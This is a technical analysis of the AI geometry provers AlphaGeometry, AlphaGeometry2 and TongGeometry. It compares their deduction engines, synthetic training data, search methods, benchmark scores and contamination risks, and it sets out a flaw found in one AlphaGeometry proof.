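AlphaGeometry2's engine is hundreds of times as fast as its predecessor, but it solves 15 problems on IMO-AG-30, only one more than its predecessor. Duan and colleagues' DD+AR engine also solves 15, while the older deductive database without AR solves only seven. TongGeometry's engine solves more than any of these, with 18. The first AlphaGeometry's engine reached 18 only after Trinh and colleagues added hand-written templates for auxiliary constructions, which 250 parallel processes tried for an hour and a half.

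The most likely explanation is that TongGeometry has rules that the others lack. Sicca and colleagues provide some evidence that rules can make this kind of difference. While rebuilding AlphaGeometry's engine, they found and added missing rules, and the new engine proved the half of Problem 1 of 2008 that the full AlphaGeometry had failed to prove. AlphaGeometry2's engine also lacks rules for some advanced techniques, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. Chervonyi and colleagues give this as a reason it failed on Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023.

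Alternatively, the conversion into TongGeometry's language may have given its engine extra points to work with. The two explanations are hard to separate without TongGeometry's rule list.

### How much of the gap lies in the engine

On IMO-AG-30, TongGeometry's engine solves four more problems than the first AlphaGeometry's, and the full system solves five more (30 against 25), so most of the gap exists before either language model adds a point to the diagram. On MO-TG-225, TongGeometry's engine solves 27 more problems and the full system 81 more (183 against 102), so the engines account for only a third of the gap.

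IMO-AG-30 may understate the role of the constructions, because it is too small to show the difference between the two systems. TongGeometry's engine left 12 problems unsolved, and the full system solved all of them. AlphaGeometry's engine left 16, and its language model helped to solve 11. On the larger MO-TG-225, TongGeometry's constructions led to proofs of 82 of the 124 problems its engine had left (66%), while AlphaGeometry's led to proofs of 28 of 151 (19%).

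Zhang and colleagues also compare the share of each system's solved problems that needed no auxiliary construction. On MO-TG-225, this share was 72.5% for AlphaGeometry and 55.2% for TongGeometry. They conclude that AlphaGeometry's success came largely from its engine and that TongGeometry makes better use of its language models. TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101 problems, nearly as many as the full AlphaGeometry system's 102, so the lower percentage does not mean that its engine solves fewer problems.

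The shares also depend heavily on the test. Sicca and colleagues note that AlphaGeometry's developers also tested it on 231 textbook and competition problems. With hand-written templates for constructions, the engine solved 92.2% of them, and the language model raised this only to 98.7%. On IMO-AG-30, the same change raised the score from 60% to 83%.

Subtracting the engine scores also underestimates the engines' contribution, because they keep working after the language model has added a point. A stronger engine can complete a proof from more of the possible additions, so for some of the 82 problems that TongGeometry solved with constructions, its rules may have mattered as much as its choice of points. The language models also depend on the engines during training. Trinh and colleagues argue that a good strategy for auxiliary constructions has to suit the particular engine, and they trained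 AlphaGeometry's model on proofs from its own engine. A third is therefore best read as a rough lower estimate of the engine's share of the gap on MO-TG-225, provided the two systems received equally helpful translations. Running both language models with the same engine would be a more direct test, but the preprint reports no such experiment.

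## The training problems each system made for itself

A language model needs many examples to learn which points are worth adding to a diagram, and human contests supply very few. AlphaGeometry, AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry were therefore all trained on problems that their own deduction engines extracted from computer-drawn diagrams.

### From a random diagram to a training problem

AlphaGeometry's generator builds a diagram one object at a time, choosing random constructions such as a point on a line or the centroid of a triangle. Building in steps keeps the premises from contradicting each other. The engine then deduces every fact it can from the diagram, any of which can serve as the goal of a problem. The program traces the goal's proof back to the premises and discards whatever the proof did not use.

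The result is a theorem with a proof. The program then identifies the auxiliary constructions, which are the points that the proof uses but the statement of the theorem doesn't need. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, the theorem is that HA is perpendicular to BC, and the proof uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to construct those lines. A triangle with its altitudes drawn fits this description.

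Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC and the point H where the perpendicular from B to AC meets the perpendicular from C to AB. It also contains D, where BH meets AC; E, where CH meets AB; and M, the midpoint of AB. The angles at D and E are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on one circle, and B, C, D and E lie on another. The circle rule gives ∠[AH, AB] = ∠[BD, DE] from the first circle and ∠[BD, DE] = ∠[BC, CE] from the second, so ∠[AH, AB] = ∠[BC, CE]. Since AB is perpendicular to CE, AH must be perpendicular to BC.

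| Points | Needed to state the fact | Used in the proof | Place in the training problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, H | Yes | Yes | Problem statement |
| D, E | No | Yes | Auxiliary constructions |
| M | No | No | Left out |

The training example gives the statement first, then D and E, then the deductions. A language model that learns to continue such texts has to produce D and E from only A, B, C, H and the goal. The generator never has to find a clever point, because it draws D and E before their use is known and then moves them from the problem to the solution.

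### AlphaGeometry's 100 million examples

Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 parallel workers for 72 hours and obtained about 500 million examples from nearly a billion random sets of premises. They rewrote each example in a standard form, with its terms in a fixed order, so that they could remove duplicates of the same problem written in different ways. That left 100 million examples, of which about 9 million had at least one auxiliary construction. They trained the language model first on all 100 million and then on the 9 million alone.

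Most of these problems are much easier than olympiad problems. Only about 0.05% of the proofs, or some 50,000, are longer than the average proof AlphaGeometry found for the benchmark. The longest has 247 steps but adds only two auxiliary points.

Much of the data made little difference to the score. When Trinh and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the examples, AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the 30 problems, compared with 25 when they used the full set.

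### AlphaGeometry2's larger diagrams

AlphaGeometry2 uses the same procedure on random diagrams twice the size. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, its theorems have up to twice as many points and premises, and its proofs have up to ten times as many steps. About half of its roughly 300 million training theorems have auxiliary points, compared with 9% of AlphaGeometry's. The researchers also balanced the types of goal to be proved.

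The new dataset is only about three times as large in total, though the preprint's introduction calls it an order of magnitude larger. But if the half-and-half mix applies to all 300 million examples, the number with auxiliary points, the ones that teach a model to add points, rose from 9 million to about 150 million.

The generator also produces problems about moving points, which the first system's data lacked. For each point, the generator records which other points determine its movement. For example, if A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, then D moves only when B or C does. These records let the generator recognise facts such as "when X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle".

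Larger diagrams made one step of the old procedure too slow, the removal of superfluous auxiliary points by rerunning the engine on different subsets. Ten auxiliary points have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. AlphaGeometry2's greedy algorithm tests each point only once. Suppose a proof uses auxiliary points P, Q and R, where R is the midpoint of PQ, and suppose that Q alone would be enough:

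1. The program starts with the point constructed last and removes R. The engine can still prove the goal, so R stays out.
2. It removes Q. The engine fails, so Q goes back in.
3. It removes P. The engine succeeds, so P stays out, leaving only Q.

The order matters because the program must still be able to draw the remaining diagram. If it had tried removing P first, it could not have placed R, the midpoint of PQ. The test would have failed and P would have stayed in the diagram permanently, although the proof doesn't need it.

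The greedy algorithm leaves no unnecessary points, but it may miss the smallest solution. If a goal follows either from one point X or from two other points Y and Z together, and the program tests X first, it will drop X and keep two points instead of one. The old exhaustive search would have found X. This matters little for training data, since an example with two useful points is still valid.

### TongGeometry's tree of constructions

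TongGeometry also starts with an empty figure. Zhang and colleagues describe the possible constructions as a finite tree in which each branch adds something to the figure. Each figure in the tree is a state, and the sequence of constructions leading to it is a path. Like AlphaGeometry's engine, TongGeometry's then uses traceback to separate problems from their auxiliary constructions.

The main difference is that the search uses statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems to choose branches, rather than choosing uniformly at random. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which statistics. They may have counted how often each construction appears, or which constructions tend to follow each other, but this is a guess. ByteDance's developers took a similar approach for Seed-Geometry, but *Seed-Prover* mentions only "data statistics" from more than 20 years of geometry problems.

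The search also keeps a buffer of promising states and can restart from them instead of from an empty diagram. This helps because interesting problems often share a figure, and a search that had to rebuild that figure each time would rarely get far beyond it. One state in the buffer contains a mixtilinear incircle, a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and, from inside, the circle through its corners. Zhang and colleagues note that a coach of the US olympiad team has called this the "richest configuration".

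Different paths can lead to the same figure, for instance by adding two midpoints in either order. China Daily credits TongGeometry with a "normalized representation" that shrinks the search space by several orders of magnitude. This presumably means giving equivalent figures one standard form, as Seed-Geometry does when it receives a new problem. The preprint contains no measurement of the saving, only counts of the repeats that remained:

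| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Paths followed, including repeats | 170.9 million |
| Unique paths | 143.4 million |
| Unique states along them | 1.85 billion |
| Configurations that need auxiliary constructions | 109.2 million |
| Unique configurations | 70.7 million |
| Problems after filtering | 6.69 billion |
| Symmetric problems | 4.10 billion |

A configuration here is a figure together with its auxiliary points, and a problem is a configuration plus a goal. Each unique path led to 0.76 configurations on average, and about a third of the configurations were duplicates.

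In a symmetric problem, swapping certain points leaves the figure unchanged, as swapping B with C and D with E does in the altitude example. About 61% of TongGeometry's problems are symmetric. Peking University's repost includes the researchers' diagram of a method for moving through the tree "while preserving symmetry".

The two teams disagree about whether symmetry is desirable. Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry's random theorems tend not to be symmetric, and they see this as an advantage because the data covers figures that people would overlook. Zhang and colleagues treat symmetry as a mark of quality, which makes sense for a system that also proposes problems to competitions. Olympiad problems are often symmetric, so training on symmetric figures may also help to solve them, but the preprint has no experiment that isolates this effect.

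### Billions of problems, 70 million configurations

The 6.69 billion problems come from 70.7 million unique configurations, an average of about 95 problems each. Problems from the same configuration share a figure and auxiliary points, and differ only in the fact to prove. The altitude example contains two such problems. One is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, and the other is to prove the step just before it, that the angle between AH and AB equals the angle between BC and CH. Both proofs need D and E, though neither goal mentions them. A model that has learned to add D and E for the first goal learns little more from the second. Unless the filter removed them, symmetric figures can add more near-copies, because every fact on one side has a mirror image on the other.

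ByteDance's developers left out the goal and trained Seed-Geometry's language model only on pairs of figures and auxiliary points. They found that this made both training and solving more manageable. The 95 problems would count as a single training example for such a model.

ByteDance also appears to count problems differently. Its rewritten generator found 230 million unique problems in just over seven days, at eight times the search efficiency of the Python version. Eight times TongGeometry's rate of 6.69 billion problems in 30 days would be more than 12 billion in a week. The number of processors may have differed, but the gap is so large that ByteDance's "problems" are probably closer to TongGeometry's configurations. Duan and colleagues also distinguish between the two, crediting TongGeometry with over 100 million configurations, from which it extracted 6 billion problems.

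TongGeometry's advantage over AlphaGeometry therefore depends heavily on whether one counts problems or configurations. It has about 740 times as many problems with auxiliary constructions, 6.69 billion against 9 million. It has at least 7.8 times as many configurations, since AlphaGeometry's 9 million examples can contain at most 9 million distinct ones. The ratio could be higher, because Trinh and colleagues do not report how many of their examples share a figure. AlphaGeometry2 has roughly 150 million examples with auxiliary constructions, so TongGeometry may not lead it in configurations.

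TongGeometry's billions of training problems are also unevenly distributed. Zhang and colleagues report that their models still fail on problems that require a series of related new points. They suspect the cause is the training data, in which the number of examples falls exponentially as constructions get longer. Adding more problems with short constructions would not fix this.

It is also unclear how much the amount of training data contributed to TongGeometry's score. Results from AlphaGeometry2 hint that a small amount can help a lot. One of its language models, working with the engine, solved 27 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50 after only 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes). The engine alone solves 16 of these. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test with less data, or how many of the 6.69 billion problems their models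 saw during training.

Zhu Yixin, one of TongGeometry's developers, told China Daily that the system follows a "small data, big task" approach. The description fits the 196 human problems, but TongGeometry's generated data is larger than AlphaGeometry's on either count.

### The same computational budget

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that they found these problems "within the same computational budget" as the existing state of the art, by which the preprint means the first AlphaGeometry. The figures bear this out:

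| | AlphaGeometry | TongGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 100,000 workers | 10,368 cores |
| Running time | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Total | 7.2 million worker-hours | 7.5 million core-hours |
| Examples with auxiliary constructions | 9 million | 6.69 billion |
| The same, per hour of one processor | 1.25 | about 900 |
| Unique configurations per hour of one processor | at most 1.25 | about 9.5 |

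The totals differ by less than 4%. This comparison assumes that each AlphaGeometry worker occupied one core, which Trinh and colleagues do not state, and that the processors were about equally fast. Even if these assumptions are off by a factor of two, the budgets are of the same order of magnitude. By the reported figures, TongGeometry used at least as many processor-hours as AlphaGeometry to generate data, so China Daily's contrast between a frugal TongGeometry and an AlphaGeometry that relies on "costly computational resources" does not apply to data generation.

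The budget covers only generating the problems, not training the language models. Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry's model from scratch, while TongGeometry's developers fine-tuned models that others had already trained on different text.

The output per hour also depends on more than the engines' speed. AlphaGeometry used most of its compute on problems that need no auxiliary construction. Its developers kept these problems because they wanted the model to learn the engine's deductions as well. TongGeometry used the 196 olympiad problems to guide its search toward configurations that do need an auxiliary construction. Some of its higher yield must come from that guidance, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a run without it.

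Zhang and colleagues' published abstract changes the comparison from one system to "existing state-of-the-art systems". By then, these included AlphaGeometry2. Chervonyi and colleagues say they scaled up the resources for generating its data, but they give neither the number of processors nor the running time, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison cannot be checked for that system.

### Human problems as a guide

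Chervonyi and colleagues object on principle to TongGeometry's approach, which they say relies on human expertise and existing problem diagrams to guide and filter its data. They write that AlphaGeometry2 "strictly starts from random diagrams", which "eliminates the risk of data contamination", the presence of test problems in the training data. A system that has seen a problem and its solution during training may only be remembering the solution.

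That description goes further than the preprint. Zhang and colleagues say that their search begins with a blank canvas. They mention statistics from the 196 problems, but not the use of the problems' diagrams as starting points. The well-known figures in the buffer appear under a heading about what the search discovered, which suggests that nobody added them by hand.

A random start rules out copying, but a generated problem can still match a test problem by coincidence. AlphaGeometry also started from random diagrams, and Trinh and colleagues found that its training data contained nearly 20 of the 231 textbook and competition problems in their second test set, but none of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. This check is better evidence than the random start that the olympiad problems were absent from the training data. However, it compares problems in a standard form, so it can miss the same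 theorem when a different construction leads to it.

AlphaGeometry2's developers also used olympiad problems. To monitor the language models during training, they used IMO problems that AlphaGeometry had already solved, and they compared search settings by how many IMO problems each one solved. This puts no test problem into the training data, but it can favour choices that happen to suit the test. Some of their models also started from versions of Gemini already trained on mathematical text, which could have included discussions of past olympiad problems. The same is possible for the pretrained models behind TongGeometry. The first AlphaGeometry's model avoids this risk because it was trained only on generated problems.

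TongGeometry's developers address contamination only for MO-TG-225, whose problems they say are absent from the training data. If their check was thorough, the system cannot have memorised those problems from its generated data. But they don't describe the check, so it is unclear whether it would detect a problem that appears in the training data with renamed points or an equivalent construction.

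Even without exact copies, MO-TG-225 is not an independent test, because its problems come from the same pool as the guiding problems. If the guiding problems often use incentres and tangent circles, the search will produce many figures that contain them, and the models will get more practice on the kinds of problem in the benchmark. Statistics from 196 problems are far too coarse to pass on individual solutions, and human contestants prepare similarly by studying past papers. But AlphaGeometry had no such preparation, so its lower score on MO-TG-225 partly reflects a test that suits TongGeometry.

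Zhang and colleagues give no equivalent assurance for the headline benchmark, IMO-AG-30. They do not say in the preprint whether any of its 30 problems were among the 196 or appeared in the generated data. A direct test would be to leave all the benchmark problems out of the guiding statistics, regenerate the data and retrain the models. Without that test, the best evidence comes from problems newer than the training data. Problem 4 of 2024 nearly meets that condition, since few written solutions existed when TongGeometry's models were trained. TongGeometry solved it, which is evidence against memorisation, but one problem cannot show how much the guiding statistics helped.

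## How each system searches for a missing construction

The language models in these systems suggest many constructions, each with a probability. The search then chooses which ones to try, and which ones to build on when one new point is not enough. AlphaGeometry ranks its attempts by probability alone. TongGeometry adds a second language model that estimates how far each attempt is from a proof. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches at once and pools the facts they prove.

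### AlphaGeometry's beam search

AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial attempts after each round and discards the rest. An attempt is the original figure plus the points added so far. With the settings that Trinh and colleagues used, the search works as follows:

1. The engine runs on the original problem. If it proves the goal, the search ends.
2. For each attempt it has kept, the program takes 32 suggestions for the next construction from the language model.
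3. The engine runs on each extended figure. If it proves the goal in any of them, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the program scores each extended attempt by the probability of its whole sequence of constructions. It keeps the 512 best (the beam size) and discards the others.
5. The program returns to step 2, for up to 16 rounds (the depth).

Without step 4, the number of attempts would multiply by 32 in each round and exceed 10²³ by the last. With it, no round has more than 512 × 32 = 16,384 new attempts.

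Trinh and colleagues also tested a much narrower search and a much shallower one. The next table adds the maximum number of attempts each setting allows, calculated from the steps above.

| Search | Beam size | Rounds | Attempts, at most | Solved in IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | – | – | – | 14 |
| Shallow | 512 | 2 | 1,056 | 21 |
| Narrow | 8 | 16 | 3,872 | 21 |
| Full | 512 | 16 | 230,432 | 25 |

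The shallow search adds at most two constructions, yet it solves seven of the 11 problems that the full system solves with the language model's help. The full search allows over 200 times as many attempts and solves only four more. So most of the solved problems in this benchmark have a short solution that the model ranks fairly high, and solutions to the rest take much more searching to find.

AlphaGeometry's search depends on good suggestions for constructions. When Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest constructions to the same engine, with detailed instructions and examples, it solved 15 problems, one more than the engine alone. AlphaGeometry's model is small, with 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), but it learned from the engine's proofs. It trained first on all 100 million generated proofs, then on only those with auxiliary constructions. The system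 solved 21 problems without the first stage of training and 23 without the second.

### TongGeometry's policy and value models

The language model assigns a construction a probability based on its training examples. This probability does not directly measure how much closer the construction brings the engine to a proof. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier provers used probability partly because they had no direct way to measure a step's usefulness.

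TongGeometry uses two fine-tuned language models to guide its search. The policy model suggests the next construction, and the value model estimates how many steps remain after it. The preprint cites DeepSeek-Coder, a model family trained largely on program code, as a source for both, so they are probably fine-tuned versions of it.

The idea comes from programs that play Go, which use one estimate to propose moves and another to judge the resulting position. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which handled the non-geometry problems at the 2024 olympiad, also uses it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that produces both estimates. Each proof step subtracts one point, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps still needed, counted along the longest branch if the proof splits into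 parts. AlphaProof learned to make these estimates from its own attempts at proofs.

TongGeometry's generated problems could supply the training examples for both models. If a solution adds three points, for example, the policy model can learn to suggest the second after the first, and the value model can learn that two more are needed after the first. The preprint mentions "process-based reward learning", which means training on each step instead of only on the final result, but doesn't describe the procedure further.

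A small example with invented numbers shows how a value estimate can keep the right branch in the search. Suppose a problem needs two new points, R and then S, and the search keeps only two attempts per round. For the first construction, the policy model ranks a midpoint M first, the foot F of a perpendicular second, and R third. The preprint does not explain how TongGeometry combines the two models' outputs, so this example scores each attempt as the natural logarithm of its probability minus the estimated number of constructions remaining.

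| First construction | Probability | Estimated constructions remaining | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.50 | 4 | −0.69 − 4 = −4.69 |
| F | 0.30 | 3 | −1.20 − 3 = −4.20 |
| R | 0.10 | 1 | −2.30 − 1 = −3.30 |

Ranking by probability keeps M and F and drops R, so the search never tries S after R, even if the policy model would then have given S a probability of 0.9. Ranking by the combined score keeps R and F. In the next round, the program adds S and the engine completes the proof.

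The value estimate can also make the search discard a correct construction. Using the combined score, the search drops M, which would be a mistake if the solution began with M and the estimate of four remaining constructions was wrong. The estimate matters less in a wider search, because a search that kept three attempts would have retained R on probability alone.

### What the value model added

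Zhang and colleagues tested TongGeometry with and without the value model on the same computer, with one graphics card:

| | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| With the policy model | 28 | 177 |
| With both models | 30 | 183 |

The preprint reports improvements of 7.1% and 3.4% from the value model. These are relative gains, from 28 to 30 problems solved on one benchmark and from 177 to 183 on the other. In absolute terms, the solve rates rose by 6.7 and 2.7 percentage points. The policy model contributed far more, adding ten problems on one benchmark and 76 on the other.

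Without its value model, TongGeometry solved 28 of the 30 problems, already more than the average gold medallist's 25.9. Adding the value model raised the total to 30. The preprint nevertheless credits "a learned value heuristics" with making TongGeometry the first system to beat the average gold medallist.

The two additional problems solved with the value model were Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 6 of 2008, which Zhang and colleagues call the hardest in the benchmark. Both can be solved without a value model. The first AlphaGeometry solved the 2000 problem using only probability to rank possible constructions, and Duan and colleagues proved the 2008 problem with added points chosen without a neural network. Seed-Geometry, ByteDance's redesign of TongGeometry, solved both with only a policy model.

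ByteDance's developers also trained a value model, but left it out of the final system. *Seed-Prover* reports that it could make results worse in an extensive search, because some of its estimates were far off. This is consistent with the TongGeometry result, because Zhang and colleagues found the benefit on limited hardware, where a search can examine few attempts and has more to gain from ranking them well. Seed-Geometry has a much faster engine and searches across many graphics cards, so it can keep attempts that a smaller search would have to drop.

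The evidence for the value model is therefore modest. A gain of two problems out of 30 could easily change with another set of problems. The gain of six on MO-TG-225 also supports the value model, but the preprint reports no repeated runs to show how much the totals vary by chance. It also omits the beam size and search depth, so readers can't work out how many attempts TongGeometry needed or whether a wider search would have closed the gap.

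### AlphaGeometry2's connected searches

AlphaGeometry2 has no separate value model. Chervonyi and colleagues instead run several beam searches in parallel, each with different settings. They call these search trees, because each attempt branches into several further attempts. The trees include:

- the original kind, which adds one point at a time;
- a kind in which the language model may add several points at once;
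- a kind that forces variety by fixing how each suggestion starts, so that equal lengths, shared lines, shared circles and right angles all get a turn;
- a deep, narrow kind, for example with a beam size of 64 and a depth of 10;
- a shallow, wide kind, for example with a beam size of 512 and a depth of 4.

When an attempt fails, the program saves any new facts the engine has proved that concern only the points of the original problem, and every other attempt, in any tree, can use them. In the triangle from the training example, where H is the point where the perpendiculars from B and C meet, proving that AH is perpendicular to BC took two extra points, D and E. Suppose a harder problem contains the same triangle, and its solution needs this fact and another new point, G. Without sharing, a single attempt would have to add all three points. Because the trees share facts, an attempt that adds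 only D and E can fail but still save the fact that AH is perpendicular to BC, and another attempt then needs to add only G.

AlphaGeometry2 also gives its language model more information. The first AlphaGeometry's model receives only the problem and the points added so far, and has to infer what the engine can already prove. AlphaGeometry2's model receives three lists:

1. facts that the engine can prove from the premises;
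2. further facts that it could prove if the goal were true;
3. further facts that hold numerically in the diagram, but that the engine can't prove either way.

The second list resembles how a contestant reasons backwards from the conclusion. In the triangle example, assuming that AH is perpendicular to BC lets the engine derive that ∠[AH, AB] = ∠[BC, CH]. The engine can't prove this equality from the premises alone, so the proof has a gap there. Equal angles often come from four points on a circle, so it makes sense to look for points, such as D and E, that create circles.

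Chervonyi and colleagues measured how much the search matters on 26 problems that need auxiliary constructions. When the language model gave only its most probable answer, the system solved two of them. With 32 varied answers per problem, but still no search tree, it solved nine. On IMO-AG-50, the full system solves 42 problems and the engine alone solves 16, a difference of 26. If these are the same 26 problems, the full search solved the other 17.

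The variety of the suggestions matters as well as their number. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks less probable words. When the developers lowered it, the suggestions became too similar, and when they raised it above the usual value of one, more of them broke the rules of the formal language.

For a single search tree, the best setting was a beam size of 128, a depth of 4 and 32 suggestions per attempt. A larger beam or more suggestions solved no more problems. This setting allows at most 9,248 attempts, about 4% of the first AlphaGeometry's maximum.

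Combining different language models helped more. The developers trained some from scratch on the geometry data, fine-tuned others from a Gemini model that had already learned from mathematical text, and trained others to use an image of the diagram. None of these variations solved more problems alone, but their suggestions differed slightly, and together they solved more. A version called "AG2 with AG1 setup", which presumably means the older way of training and searching, solved 38 of the 50 problems, compared with 42 for the full system. The paper does not separate the contribution of the shared facts from that of the extra models and trees.

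### Problem 4 of 2024

AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry both solved the geometry problem from the 2024 olympiad. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) lists Dominik Burek of Poland as the proposer. In the problem, triangle ABC has AB < AC < BC, and I is the centre of its inscribed circle. X is a point on BC, other than C, such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle. Y is a point on BC, other than B, such that the line through Y parallel to AB touches it too. Line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants must prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

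The difficulty, according to Chervonyi and colleagues, is that angle KIL combines midpoints with the centre of the inscribed circle, and these usually have little to do with each other. They say that contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. TongGeometry's new point Z removes the difficulty by making I a midpoint as well. The first of its two proofs places Z on line AI so that I is halfway between A and Z, and the main steps are as follows:

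1. **Z lies on both parallel lines.** A half turn about I moves A to Z and leaves the inscribed circle in place. It moves AC to the parallel line through X, and AB to the parallel line through Y. Since A is on both AC and AB, Z is on both of the other lines. (The engine reaches the same result with congruent triangles.)
2. **C, P, Y and Z lie on one circle.** A, B, C and P are on a circle, so ∠[CP, CB] = ∠[AP, AB]. Y is on BC, Z is on AP, and ZY is parallel to AB, so the equation becomes ∠[CP, CY] = ∠[ZP, ZY]. The circle follows. In the same way, B, P, X and Z lie on one circle.
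3. **KI is parallel to CZ.** K and I are the midpoints of two sides of triangle ACZ. Similarly, LI is parallel to BZ.
4. **The angles at I move to Y and X.** From the parallel lines and the first circle, ∠[AI, KI] = ∠[PZ, CZ] = ∠[PY, BC]. From the other pair of parallels and the second circle, ∠[AI, LI] = ∠[PX, BC].
5. **Subtracting gives the result.** The difference between the two equations is ∠[KI, LI] = ∠[PX, PY], which is the goal in full angles.

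The printed proof has 33 numbered lines. It also uses the points where the inscribed circle touches AC, AB and the two parallel lines, but does not list them as constructions, so they seem to come from the translation into the formal language. Zhang and colleagues found that Z also appears in the official solution. Xianbang Wang, a gold medallist at the 2024 olympiad, checked both of TongGeometry's proofs and judged them correct.

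AlphaGeometry2 uses the midpoint L differently, by adding a point E on line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. L is the midpoint of the hypotenuse AB, so it is equally far from A, B and E. Angle BIY is also a right angle, which makes triangles ABE and YBI similar. Triangles ALE and IPC are similar too, and from the side ratios of these pairs the engine proves that angle AIK equals angle BYP and angle AIL equals angle CXP. X and Y are on BC, so these are the same two equalities as in step 4 of TongGeometry's proof, and both systems complete the proof in the same way.

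Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 solved the problem "within 30 seconds", consistent with the 19 seconds Google DeepMind had announced. Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee for that olympiad, gave the solution all seven points.

### Solutions that need several linked points

Problem 4 of 2024 needed only one added point, but it was hard for programs because that point was difficult to identify. Problems that need a long sequence of points are hard in a different way. If the language model gives the correct next point a probability of 0.1 each time, a correct sequence of four has a probability of one in 10,000. The search also discards some partial sequences in each round, and it can discard the correct one because the first few points may not yet look useful.

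TongGeometry still fails on problems of this kind, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the shortage of long constructions in its training data. The value model should help by identifying attempts that are making progress, but it is trained on the same data, so its estimates are probably least reliable for long sequences.

The language model can instead write out the whole sequence at once, without waiting for the engine after each point. ByteDance tried this for Seed-Geometry, and *Seed-Prover* reports that it did significantly worse than adding one construction at a time with beam search. In some of AlphaGeometry2's search trees, the language model can add several points before the engine runs, but the developers found that it often needed further turns to add the rest.

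The longest example Chervonyi and colleagues describe is a problem proposed for the 2009 olympiad but not used. Triangle ABC has an inscribed circle with centre I, and X, Y and Z are the centres of the inscribed circles of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The task is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, ABC is too. They knew only of proofs that used calculation or contradiction, and had expected their system to fail. AlphaGeometry2 found a proof that adds 13 points, most of them centres of circles through three existing points. Seed-Geometry did not solve this problem, although it solved more of the hard unused problems overall than AlphaGeometry2. That fits the weakness reported for TongGeometry, but it is only one problem, and Seed-Geometry may have failed for another reason. TongGeometry left 42 problems in MO-TG-225 unsolved, and the preprint does not report how many of them need long constructions.

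## The scores and the correctness of the proofs

The next table shows how many problems each full system solved, using its engine, language models and search together. The figures come from Zhang et al. and Chervonyi et al., and a dash means neither team reported a score for that test.

| System | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (83%) | 27 (54%) | 102 (45%) |
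| TongGeometry | 30 (100%) | – | 183 (81%) |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 (100%) | 42 (84%) | – |

Only the first AlphaGeometry has a score on all three tests. TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 share just one test, and both got full marks on it. TongGeometry has no score on IMO-AG-50, but it would be at least 31, because that set includes the 30 problems of the smaller benchmark and Problem 4 of 2024, all of which TongGeometry solved. To match AlphaGeometry2's 42, it would have to solve 11 of the other 19 problems.

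### What a lead of five problems shows

TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, and AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them. Only the five problems that AlphaGeometry didn't solve help to decide which system is better.

An exact paired test calculates how often chance would produce such a one-sided result. If the systems were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be like a fair coin toss. The probability that all five such problems favour TongGeometry would be 1/2⁵, or one in 32, and the probability that all five favour the same system, whichever it is, would be one in 16. This gives p = 0.0625, slightly above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

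The benchmark was too small to settle whether the systems are equally good. AlphaGeometry scored 25, so even a perfect score by TongGeometry could not have brought the p-value below 0.05.

MO-TG-225 is much more informative, with TongGeometry ahead by 81 problems. The preprint gives only totals for this set, not the number of problems that AlphaGeometry alone solved, but that number cannot exceed the 42 that TongGeometry missed. If it were 42, TongGeometry alone would have solved 123. The chance that 165 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly is less than one in a billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the lead.

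However, the test doesn't account for bias, and both the choice of problems and their translation may favour TongGeometry on the larger set. The preprint also doesn't give the hardware or search settings used for AlphaGeometry on these problems, only the time limit, which was 90 minutes per problem for every system. Even so, bias would have to account for many problems to erase TongGeometry's lead. If it had kept AlphaGeometry from solving 40, TongGeometry would still lead by 41.

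### Why the tie at 30 cannot rank the systems

The paired test can't separate TongGeometry from AlphaGeometry2, because both solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 and the test depends on problems that only one system solved. A perfect score is also only a rough measure of a system's true ability. A system that could solve 90.5% of problems of this kind would still get all 30 right about one time in 20, so either system could be several percentage points better than the other even though their scores are the same.

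Showing which system is stronger would require harder or more varied problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems in the smaller set but only 12 of the 20 that IMO-AG-50 adds. The TongGeometry preprint reports no attempt at IMO-AG-50, so it doesn't show how TongGeometry would do on the added problems.

### The error in AlphaGeometry's proof

One of AlphaGeometry's 25 successes has a faulty proof. In their December 2025 preprint, Duan and colleagues identified a mistake in step 9 of AlphaGeometry's published solution to Problem 1 of 2020, which asks for a proof that three lines meet at one point. They repeated the finding in the July 2026 conference version.

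The step relies on three facts about lines, that P, A and M lie on one line, that A, Z and D do, and that A, D and E do. It also uses two equalities, ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE. From these it concludes that the angle between PO and AM equals the angle between DO and AZ. Taking the two sides separately shows the gap:

1. PM and AM are the same line, so the angle between PO and AM is ∠OPM, which equals ∠ONM.
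2. DE and AZ are the same line, so the angle between DO and AZ is ∠ODE, which equals ∠ONE.
3. The conclusion therefore requires ∠ONM = ∠ONE. Both of these full angles are measured from the line NO, so they are equal only if NM and NE are the same line.

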